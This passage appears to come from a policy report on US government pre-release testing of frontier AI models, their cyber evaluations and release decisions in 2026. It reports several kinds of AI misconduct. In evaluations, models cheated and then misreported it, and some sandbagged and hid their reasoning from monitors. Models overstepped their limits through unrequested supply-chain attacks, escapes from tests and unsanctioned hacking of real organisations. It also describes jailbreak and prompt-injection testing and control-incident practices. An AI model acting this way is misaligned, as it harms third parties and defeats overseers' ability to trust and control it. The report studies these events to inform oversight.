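The June framework could complicate this cooperation. In October, Conner listed as an unanswered question whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it did, UK AISI, the better-funded government tester, might have to wait until the American testers had finished, and developers would be without its help during the month when findings are most useful.

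### Protecting the model and the tests

The order makes government access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The order defines none of these terms. In June, the law firm Ropes & Gray advised developers to study the details before opting in, because the parties still had to negotiate them. The framework that followed in August is secret, including any standard terms it contains.

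For developers, confidentiality and nondisclosure rules cover more than the model itself, because a competitor or stock trader could profit from knowing its launch date, its test scores or even that it exists. Cybersecurity rules protect the weights, which may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce but fit on a few storage drives. Insider-risk rules deal with people who have authorized access, such as an evaluator who copies a file or takes knowledge of the test results to a rival. The Trade Secrets Act already makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose a company's trade secrets, but prosecuting the employee would not recover leaked weights.

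CAISI coordinates testing through a task force called TRAINS, which had participants from more than 10 agencies by May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The Department of Energy, a founding member, brought in ten of its national laboratories. Including these agencies improves the tests because they know things about nuclear and biological weapons that no AI company should be expected to know, but each one is also another place from which a model or a result could leak.

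Limits on how reviewers may use the models deserve more attention than they have had. The NSA breaks into foreign computer systems as part of its work, and the order gives it a leading role in examining models chosen for their skill at hacking. Without a rule against it, the agency could use a borrowed model for its own operations during the 30 days. Some developers might not object, but others would want to know, particularly if they sell to customers abroad. Ropes & Gray raised a similar problem for developers based outside the United States, whose home governments may not like them handing models to an American intelligence agency.

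The government has secrets to protect as well. If evaluators run the classified benchmark through a developer's servers, the developer can record the questions and could train its next model on them. A detailed report on a test of a model's nuclear or biological knowledge could also help someone build a weapon. Testing on the government's own classified computers would keep the questions from the developer, but the developer would have to install its model there, which is the transfer it has most reason to fear. The tests could instead run on isolated machines that the developer owns and cleared government staff operate. This would take longer to set up, but neither side would have to give up its most valuable secret.

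Involving trusted partners means having to trust another group of people. Steptoe, a law firm, pointed out that the order does not define these partners or settle how the intellectual-property protections would apply to them.

### What a month costs a developer

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the median stay at the top of its capability index, which combines results from many benchmarks, was about seven weeks (49 days) between February 2024 and June 2026. A 30-day window is about 60% of that typical lead, and the 51 days before public release in the calendar above are slightly longer than it. The abandoned 90-day window would have been nearly twice as long as the lead. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a commentary on the community site LessWrong, says the cut to 30 days was probably a good change because 90 days is longer than a product cycle.

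These percentages overstate the loss in some respects. A developer doesn't lose 30 days of sales if it would have spent those days running its own final tests, preparing its servers or briefing customers. If the leading companies all face the same one-month delay, their models launch in the same order and each lead lasts as long as before. And a company overtaken on an index doesn't lose all its customers at once, because businesses are slow to change suppliers.

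But the delay can do more harm than the median lead suggests. Half of the leads were shorter than seven weeks, so some models would lose the top position before they went on sale. Rivals may not wait at all, because they have declined to take part or because their models are exempt, as Chinese open-weight models are. *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk advisory firm RANE, warned that the administration's restrictions could slow American innovation and shift business to Chinese competitors. Delays also hurt customers, and Levi and colleagues advised those waiting for new models to prepare for them.

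Uncertainty may be worse for a developer than a 30-day wait. A company can plan around a known delay much more easily than around a partners' stage of unknown length, or a government request to turn an open launch into a limited one, as happened with GPT-5.6. RANE reported that OpenAI complied but objected to making such a process the lasting norm. A published timetable would remove much of this uncertainty without shortening the reviewers' testing time.

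### What evaluators can finish in a month

Thirty days include about 22 working days, which is enough for a prepared team to run automated benchmarks, have specialists spend a week or two attacking the model, and write up what they found. The team would struggle to build new tests for an ability it didn't expect, or to retest the model after the developer repairs a flaw.

Evaluators have been fairly open about working in a hurry. When the American and British institutes tested OpenAI's o1 in 2024, they called their findings preliminary and said they had limited time and resources. METR gave a similar warning in its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3. It had tested the model in a relatively short time, with only simple agent software (the programs that let a model use tools), and it expected more effort to produce higher scores. Rushed testing therefore tends to make a model look less capable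 than it is.

*OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (Criddle, Financial Times, 2025) reported that some testers were getting only days with new models. One person who had tested GPT-4, released in 2023, said that they had six months and that some dangerous capabilities were found only two months in. On that timeline, a 30-day review would have missed them. Testers now have better automated tools and know more about what to look for, so the comparison with GPT-4 is probably too pessimistic. But the models are also far more capable, so there is more for testers to miss.

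A shortage of staff and money may limit reviews more than a shortage of time. The Associated Press reported that CAISSI has $10 million a year, which is about $820,000 per 30 days for every model and all its other work. The NSA has far greater resources, but outsiders can't see how many people it assigns to these reviews. After the government restricted GPT-5.6, Saif Khan, a former technology adviser in the Biden administration, complained that there had been "no hiring of experts that you need to do this work", PYMNTS reported.

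Evaluators could probably make the best use of a short review window by starting work before it opens. CAISI's agreements already allow evaluators to see models before release, and the order lets developers consult the government while a model is still under development. Evaluators could do the slow work on an early version, such as building tests and learning the model's weaknesses, then use the final month to check whether the near-finished version behaves differently. Starting early would make the confidentiality terms more important, because outsiders would have access to an unfinished model for longer, but it would add little or nothing to the delay before launch.

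## Testing the model and reading the results

Once evaluators have access to a model, they describe the harm that concerns them and choose tasks to stand in for it. They run the tasks repeatedly, trying to get the model's best performance, and score the results. They then test the safeguards and write down what they think the evidence supports. A mistake at any step can make a dangerous model look harmless, and some mistakes make a model look more capable than it is.

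### From a threat model to a set of tasks

A threat model describes who or what might cause harm, with what resources, and what the AI would contribute. "Hackers could misuse it" is too vague to test. OpenAI defines its highest level of cyber risk, Critical, much more specifically. A model reaches that level if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working exploits for them. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. A fair test would have the model work alone, without hints, against targets with real defences, rather than answer a written quiz about hacking.

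One of the two main kinds of cyber task UK AISI uses is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model has to break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. But each challenge tests a skill in isolation, and a real attack involves dozens of steps in sequence.

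The institute therefore also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. One of them, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first exploring it to taking it over completely. The institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, finishing in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

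The range had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had been given access, but that the test could not show how it would do against good defences.

The institute then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Zero Energy has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. On December 1, UK AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

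This is a considerable advance on the April result, but the test was still easier than a real attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the evaluators had disabled the models' safeguards, no security team was responding, and a router error let the models reach protected systems sooner than intended. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the result did not prove that AI could reliably compromise any hardened organisation, but he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves.

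In the private evaluator Irregular's September results, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model found and exploited several previously unknown flaws in real software. It left most of the medium and hard challenges unsolved and solved none in the top category. "Hardened" targets evidently vary widely in difficulty, so a result on one is only limited evidence of how a model will do on another.

### Biology, chemistry and autonomy

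In biology and chemistry, the usual threat model is a person with limited training who uses the AI to do something that would otherwise need an expert. Question-and-answer tests are quick to run, but they measure knowledge, and much of the difficulty in laboratory work is practical. Better evidence comes from studies in which people attempt harmless laboratory tasks with and without the model's help. These studies need volunteers, laboratories and time, so they are hard to fit into a 30-day review.

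By late 2025 models were beating PhD-level researchers on scientific knowledge tests and helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work previously out of their reach, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) described a test of whether coding agents could rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. If they can, restricting access to those tools gives less protection than their makers hope.

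Autonomy tests check whether a model can act without its operators' direction or against their wishes, for example by copying itself to another computer or escaping a sandbox, the sealed environment it is supposed to work in. UK AISI published a benchmark for self-replication in 2025 and one for sandbox escape in March 2026. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reported in December 2025 that the institute had seen early signs of such abilities only in tightly controlled experiments, and no spontaneous harmful behaviour, but events in the summer of 2026 made that assessment out of date.

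The US order applies only to the cyber tests, because it defines a covered model by cyber capability alone. It applies to autonomy only where autonomy overlaps with cyber capability, as when a cyber range shows that a model can work alone for many hours. The August framework may extend to biology and chemistry, and developers can volunteer for such tests under their separate agreements with the Commerce Department's centre.

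### Getting the model's best performance

Elicitation means bringing out the most a model can do, through prompts, tools, extra training and enough computing. Evaluators usually measure the computing by the number of tokens the model reads and writes. On The Last Ones, UK AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit, and the institute expected better results with more tokens.

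The institute deliberately allows far fewer tokens when it measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with a given reliability. Task length is measured by how long a human expert would take. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the limit is 2.5 million tokens per task. Under that limit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. The low limit keeps old and new models comparable, but the institute acknowledges that the limit understates what the new ones can do.

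Someone tracking progress needs the fixed token budget, while an official deciding whether a model has crossed a danger threshold needs the larger one. A score is therefore hard to interpret without its token budget, and this includes scores on the NSA's secret benchmark. If its evaluators use a small budget, a model could stay below the threshold in the test but exceed it when a customer pays for more computing.

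Results also depend on which version of the model is tested. After the April evaluation, UK AISI received a version of Mythos Preview saved later in its development. The newer version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower", a range built around industrial control systems, in 3 of 10. The earlier version had got stuck on the ordinary office-computing part of Cooling Tower. AISI concluded that capability can jump without the release of a new model.

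### How many runs are enough

Models generate their answers partly at random, so the same model can finish a task on one attempt and fail on the next. Evaluators therefore repeat each task and report the share of attempts that succeed. If a model finishes 3 of 10 attempts, the best single estimate of its true success rate is 30%, but with so few attempts the true rate could be much higher or lower.

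A confidence interval shows how much. The Wilson interval suits small samples because, unlike the simplest textbook formula, it doesn't shrink to nothing when a model fails or succeeds every time. For a success rate p in n runs, the 95% interval is:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

With p = 0.3 and n = 10, the interval is 0.36 ± 0.25, or roughly 11% to 60%. The table gives the intervals for the main British results.

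| Model | Range | Runs finished | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 74–100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 76–100% |

The newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded twice as often on The Last Ones, but the two intervals overlap between 31% and 60%. This overlap doesn't prove the versions are equal. However, Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.37, far above the usual cut-off of 0.05, so chance could easily account for the gap. Evaluators would need about 40 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 30% to 60%. The newer version is probably better,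 but its success on Cooling Tower is stronger evidence of that.

Halving the margin of error takes about four times as many runs, because the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs. A margin of m either way takes roughly z²p(1 − p)/m² runs, where p is the rate being measured and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. At a rate of 30%, a margin of 10 percentage points takes 3.84 × 0.21 ÷ 0.01, or about 80 runs, and a margin of 5 points takes about 320.

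In Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and $168 of tokens, so 80 such runs would cost about $13,000. Even an agency with $10 million a year can afford that, and it can run many attempts at once. Checking the runs is harder, because the median run used 73 million tokens and 80 of them would produce nearly 6 billion, far more than people could read. UK AISI has released a tool that adds runs only where the results are still uncertain, which seems a sensible way to save money and reviewers' time.

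A model that fails a task ten times in a row may still be able to do it. If its true success rate is q, the probability of ten straight failures is (1 − q)¹⁰. That probability falls to 5% when q is about 26%, so the true rate could still be as high as 26% (a one-sided 95% bound). At that rate, an attacker who tried five times would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. Evaluators would need 59 straight failures to lower the bound to 5%.

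These calculations cover only chance variation within a particular test. Eighty runs on The Last Ones would show how often a model beats that range, but not whether another network would be harder, and more runs can't make up for having only two ranges.

### Scoring what the model did

A model can pass a capture-the-flag challenge by returning the hidden text, even if it found the text by searching the internet or attacking the evaluation software. Associated Press quotes Sayash Kapoor, a researcher at Berkeley, on the same problem with an agent that books flights. The final booking can look fine even though the agent made a huge mistake on the way, and only the full record of its steps would reveal it.

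In July 2026 UK AISI used an automated monitor to look for cheating in its cyber evaluations, which it defined as going outside the task's scope or breaking its rules to reach the goal. Every model in the analysis tried to cheat some of the time, according to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. The rate did not rise steadily with capability, and the institute suspects that the details of training matter more. The monitor can miss cheating, so the reported rates are minimums.

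When asked, the models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. Cheating can therefore inflate a score or ruin an evaluation. AISI wrote that cheating had significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's staff review transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and say that, to the best of their knowledge, the results contain no undetected cheating. This checking takes time that a short review may not allow.

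### Testing the safeguards

After testing the model with its safeguards off, evaluators check how hard it is to get the finished product to do the same things. Testers called red-teamers look for jailbreaks, prompts that make a model ignore its safety rules. A universal jailbreak works on many different requests.

The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology reported in December 2025 that the time UK AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between one model generation and the next, roughly a 40-fold increase. The testers still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested. Hours of expert work may deter a casual user, but probably not a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service.

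Safeguard scores also need to be read with repeated attacks in mind. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of the model against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the model reads. The share of attacks it resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, an attacker would have needed about 18 tries for an even chance of success at the old rate and about 330 at the new one. That is a large improvement, but an automated attacker can make 330 attempts quickly.

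In OpenAI's test of jailbreaks that unfold over several messages, the model passes at a given number of attempts only if it resists all of them. The company ran its jailbreak tests without the filters that protect the public product, so the tests measure only one layer of defence. A full safeguard test would also attack the finished product with all its layers in place.

### Whether Astra would attack unasked

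UK AISI's September 2026 evaluation of GPT-6 Astra mainly examined the model's behaviour. Before the public release, the institute put the model in simulated environments, with no live systems involved, and recorded whether it attacked software outside the scope of its assignment. The classifiers meant to block such activity were off. Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) in 29.2% of runs. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

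The gap between Astra and Sol is probably too large to be due to chance. The percentages would fit 14 and 3 attacks in 48 runs each, and those counts would give intervals of about 18–43% and 2–17%, which don't overlap.

Ambiguous instructions explain only some of the behaviour. When the institute rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack. It often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval.

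The main limitation is that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently. A model might behave better because it suspects that someone is watching, or attack more freely because it believes that nobody can get hurt. The institute said only that it was "possible" the model would attempt the same thing outside a simulation, and that OpenAI's normal safeguards should block it.

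OpenAI's own tests were more favourable to Astra. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, and OpenAI described it as the better-aligned model. OpenAI's simulation drew on its staff's everyday work, while the institute used information from earlier incidents to build situations in which models were likely to go wrong. The two findings could both be correct, because a model can be more reliable in everyday work but worse in a rare situation. A reviewer who saw only OpenAI's figure would have missed that difference.

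### Why a low score can mislead

Weak elicitation is the most common reason for a misleadingly low score. The model could have done better, but the evaluators didn't give it enough tokens, the right tools or a well-designed prompt.

A saturated test causes a different error. Once models solve nearly everything in it, their scores stop rising even if their abilities keep improving. UK AISI's set of shorter cyber tasks contains only six that would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. By May 2026, Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with the low token limit. An estimate of its time horizon from those tasks would reflect the limits of the test more than the model's ability. Replacement tests take months to build and may not last much longer, as Zero Energy demonstrated.

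Models are hardest to test when they recognise the test. In April 2026 AISI described putting an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite the staff's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and worked out a timeline of some of AISI's research. Models that can do this can probably tell many artificial tests from ordinary work.

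A model that recognised a dangerous-capability test could also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI reported that Astra could underperform without detection when instructed to evade monitoring. It was also better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to put incriminating information there. The result doesn't show that Astra evades detection unprompted, but it makes written reasoning with no sign of sandbagging even weaker evidence that a model tried its best.

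No single remedy works well. Fine-tuning can recover some hidden abilities, as the experiment with password-locked models showed. More realistic environments make tests harder for the model to recognise. Reviewers can also look for odd patterns, such as failing easy tasks after solving hard ones. At the least, they should report how often the model appeared to recognise the test, so that readers can discount the result accordingly.

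### Writing the judgement

A useful written conclusion to an evaluation includes the exact model version tested, whether its safeguards were on, the token budget, the number of runs and the main ways the test differed from the real world. It should also distinguish between finding little evidence of a risk in tests and not having tested for it.

In August 2026 OpenAI wrote that it "cannot rule out" that the model Astra had reached the Critical level. This modest claim was helpful because OpenAI didn't treat missing evidence as evidence of safety. By September Astra had built a complete attack on a web browser and combined several flaws to take full control of a hardened operating system, and OpenAI concluded that the model met the Critical threshold.

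Most of the judgements that CAISI published before it stopped were either tentative, like its preliminary findings on o1, or comparative. In July 2026, CAISI and UK AISI published another preliminary assessment, of the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3. According to UK AISI, they found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models on cyber capability.

That helps policymakers judge the race with China but not whether Kimi K3 is dangerous, because a model can trail the leader and still be good enough to break into a hospital's computers. A lead also doesn't last long. The same month, the British institute found that recent open models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

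### When the test causes the harm

To test hacking ability, evaluators give a capable model hacking tools and usually switch off its safeguards. Hugging Face disclosed in July 2026 that autonomous AI agents had broken into its platform, and OpenAI later confirmed that they had escaped from one of its internal tests of this kind, Help Net Security reported.

OpenAI tightened its controls on training and evaluation to fix weaknesses that the breach had exposed. For Astra, which OpenAI said had played no part in the breach, it later encrypted the model's saved versions and added monitoring that alerts staff who can stop a run. It also began requiring alignment tests before internal use, according to the system card.

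Government testers also had an incident the same month. UK AISI reported that it was comparing two cyber ranges, using seven models and 122 runs. It documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Some were directed at real people and organisations. OpenAI explained that the institute had turned on internet access so that agents could download tools and work more like a human attacker. The institute had told the agents which networks they could attack, but not how they could use the open internet.

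An isolated test is safer but less like real conditions. Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the institute ran every Zero Energy evaluation with the internet off. For models this capable, that was surely the better choice, because a somewhat less realistic score is a minor drawback compared with the risk of a model attacking strangers.

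On October 16, 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for managing incidents during training and evaluation. According to the National Law Review, the agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. The AI system is the source of such an incident, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident a computer system is the target. The agencies separately define a near-miss, which presents a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

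The practices fall into five stages:

- **Prepare.** Give agents only the access they need, restrict their network connections, and assume that they will often find and exploit mistakes in the setup. Senior leaders should be satisfied with the level of risk before a run starts.
- **Detect.** Monitor the model, its software, the computer and the network, keep the monitors out of the agents' reach, and test the monitors too.
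- **Respond.** Shut down the affected agents automatically, pause similar ones and preserve the evidence.
- **Recover.** Verify that containment works before restarting, for example by replaying the incident against the new controls.
- **Report.** Notify affected parties, meet legal reporting duties, and share details with the government and, where appropriate, the public.

The agencies also recommend that outside auditors assess the controls, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Government evaluators should meet the same standard, since they run the same kind of test on the same models. One risk assessment can cover several runs, so the preparation need not take up much of a 30-day window.

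A co-founder of the security company Mitiga objected in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the document is written for laboratories. Four developers disclosed roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions between July and October, and the writer's own tally is probably over 80. About half of the incidents reached outside parties, none of which was training or evaluating an agent at the time. The objection is a little too strong, because under the practices developers should notify victims and share timelines with them. But the practices offer little help to an organisation trying to detect an intruding agent on its own, and according to the article, OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach.

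The definition also leaves out actions that an attacker induces through prompt injection, since it treats them as instructed. That is reasonable for testing whether a model departed from its instructions, but the damage to a victim may be the same in either case. NIST also plans to revise its general incident-response guidance. It is considering one part for cybersecurity incidents involving AI and another for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

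## Turning results into a release decision

Once a model has been tested, someone still has to decide what to do with it. They may have to judge whether it is so good at finding software flaws that hospitals and banks should get it before the public does, or whether a way around its safeguards is serious enough to justify taking it offline. In the United States, the developer makes these decisions unless the government intervenes using a power it has under some other law.

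### The possible outcomes and who controls them

| Outcome | What happens | The developer's part | The government's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release as planned | Customers get the model on the intended date | Decides | Can advise against it |
| Release with stronger safeguards | The developer first adds filters, monitoring or refusal training | Decides, and builds the safeguards | Can ask for changes and test them |
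| Staged release | Selected organisations get the model before everyone else | Decides, and proposes partners | Can help select the partners |
| Delay | The launch date slips, or the developer drops the version altogether | Decides | Can ask, but can't compel a delay under the June order |
| Withdrawal | The developer switches off a model already on sale | Can do this at any time | Can force it through other laws, such as export controls |

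These outcomes can overlap, so one set of test results can lead to two release decisions. Anthropic, for example, sells the same underlying model as Fable, which has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, and as Mythos, which has fewer safeguards and goes to selected organisations. These models can be withdrawn only because they run on servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners control.

### The clause against mandatory licensing

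Section 3(c) of the June order stops officials from using the order to require licensing, preclearance or permits for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new AI models. The order does not define these three terms. In ordinary legal use, a licence is permission to carry on an activity, and preclearance is official approval of a product before it goes on sale.

Ropes & Gray wrote that the clause reinforces the administration's stated commitment to a voluntary approach. But the clause is narrower than a ban on licensing, because officials can still rely on other statutes. The word "mandatory" also leaves room for a voluntary approval process. Because the order creates no enforceable rights, a developer who thought officials had indirectly imposed preclearance would have to sue under another law.

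### How Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, a week after Trump signed the order and almost two months before officials finished the framework. Before the release, the American government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

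At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a directive to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including US residents and its own staff. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig described it as the first known American use of export-control powers of this kind. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

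The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced it to a report by Amazon researchers, whose prompts had led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. RANE (2026) reported that the White House became concerned about China's access to the model.

Whether this justified a recall depends on which requests the bypass let through. Anthropic sets its filters to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It calls these probably harmless requests a safety margin. A minor jailbreak lets through only requests in that margin, while a narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous ability.

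Anthropic considered Amazon's finding minor. In its own tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. If those results are right, the order kept foreign users from something they could easily get elsewhere. But Anthropic had a lot of money at stake when it ran the tests, and the government's side of the argument is missing. Gold (2026) reported for CNN in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that the company had worked with officials on risks that remained undisclosed.

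The non-profit Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* argued for intervening on the grounds that if people could easily jailbreak Fable's safeguards, the model could pose foreseeable national-security risks on a scale that might prompt government action against any other technology. That seems right, but a single narrow bypass is weak evidence that the safeguards were easy to break. Anthropic replied that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible at present, so applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new launches. It did not object to the government having the power to block a model, but wanted that power to come from a statute, with a transparent process and a factual basis.

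The company and the government then worked on a fix. Anthropic trained a new filter that stops Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought that about the old safeguards too, the recall is harder to explain.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic on June 26 that "certain trusted partners" could use Mythos 5 again, according to Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026). He lifted the export controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. In a letter, Lutnick reportedly wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on future releases and report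 malicious activity, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*.

The episode exposed a gap between finding a flaw and deciding what to do about it. Software companies have a common scale for rating vulnerabilities, but no equivalent exists for jailbreaks. Anthropic has begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on four things:

- how far it takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
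- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little work someone needs to turn it into an attack
- how easily other people could find it

Amazon's technique would probably score low on the first criterion but might score fairly high on ease of use, because Anthropic described it as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Officials and developers would still have to agree on how much each score counts. A scale drafted by companies that sell AI models also needs an outside check, since they would all benefit from rating most jailbreaks as minor.

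### The request to stagger GPT-5.6

With Fable still offline, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff on Wednesday, June 24, that the government wanted GPT-5.6 released first to a short list of trusted partners. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that officials would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview. The request came out of talks with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House's science office. Stan described it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

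Press accounts describe a request, not a legal order, and attribute it to general concern about the model's cyber capabilities. They name no specific flaw. But the government seems to have wanted something close to clearance. The blog longerramblings, in *Fables*, quoted Axios reporting that Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had "tested and approved the model".

OpenAI opened the limited preview on June 26, the same day Lutnick restored some partners' access to Mythos 5. OpenAI called the arrangement a "short-term step" and said it was working with officials on a repeatable process for later models, according to the Center for AI Safety.

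An advance request is much less disruptive than a recall, because no business depends on the model yet. The longerramblings post argued that staging also makes senior officials more likely to realize what the models can do. But approving customers one at a time slows a launch and gives officials a say in which companies get a new commercial tool first.

### Two Astra models, one restricted and one shelved

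GPT-6 Astra was the first major model publicly known to have been submitted after officials finished the framework. CBS News reported that Altman called the process "productive". The agencies have not said what they found or how long they took, and the public does not know whether they asked for changes.

OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the company's Critical threshold for cyber risk, and it began a staged release on September 3. Some cybersecurity customers got the model that day, and other paying customers were to follow. The release excluded users on the free tier and the cheapest paid plan, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*.

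The public version refuses advanced cyber tasks, such as writing a working exploit to prove that a flaw is real. Vetted professionals can apply for looser limits through Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for defenders, to confirm vulnerabilities and analyse malware. These details come from Standart's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*, a Bulgarian news report. The staged release annoyed paying subscribers who had expected immediate access, and within hours Altman had apologised for a "messy rollout", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*.

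OpenAI's next decision was stricter. In late September it held back an updated version, GPT-6.1 Astra, saying the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports this explanation and mentions no government request. OpenAI never released that version and launched a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17.

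The order's benchmark, which scores only hacking skill, would probably have missed GPT-6.1 Astra's problem.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What testers found | A narrow way around Fable's safeguards | Strong cyber ability; no specific flaw made public | Critical cyber ability, by OpenAI's own standard | A tendency to exceed its instructions |
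| Who asked for action | Commerce Department, after Amazon's report | Two White House offices | OpenAI; any government request is secret | OpenAI |
| Authority | Export controls | None cited in press accounts | OpenAI's safety framework | OpenAI's own decision |
| How long it took | 19 days offline for Fable 5; about two weeks for the first Mythos 5 users | At least 12 days between preview and public release | About a month from OpenAI's first warning to the staged launch | Nearly two months until a successor |
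| What changed | New filter; promises to cooperate on later releases | Government approved the early customers | Public version refuses advanced cyber tasks | OpenAI dropped the version |

Government pressure produced the two June decisions. As far as outsiders can tell, OpenAI made the September ones on its own. The change may be because the August framework eased tensions between the government and AI companies, or because companies now restrict their models before officials ask. The Hugging Face breach in July also gave OpenAI strong reasons to be careful.

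### How the November launches were reviewed

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all launched major models in November. Outsiders tested at least some of them before release, but there seems to be no public confirmation that an American agency did.

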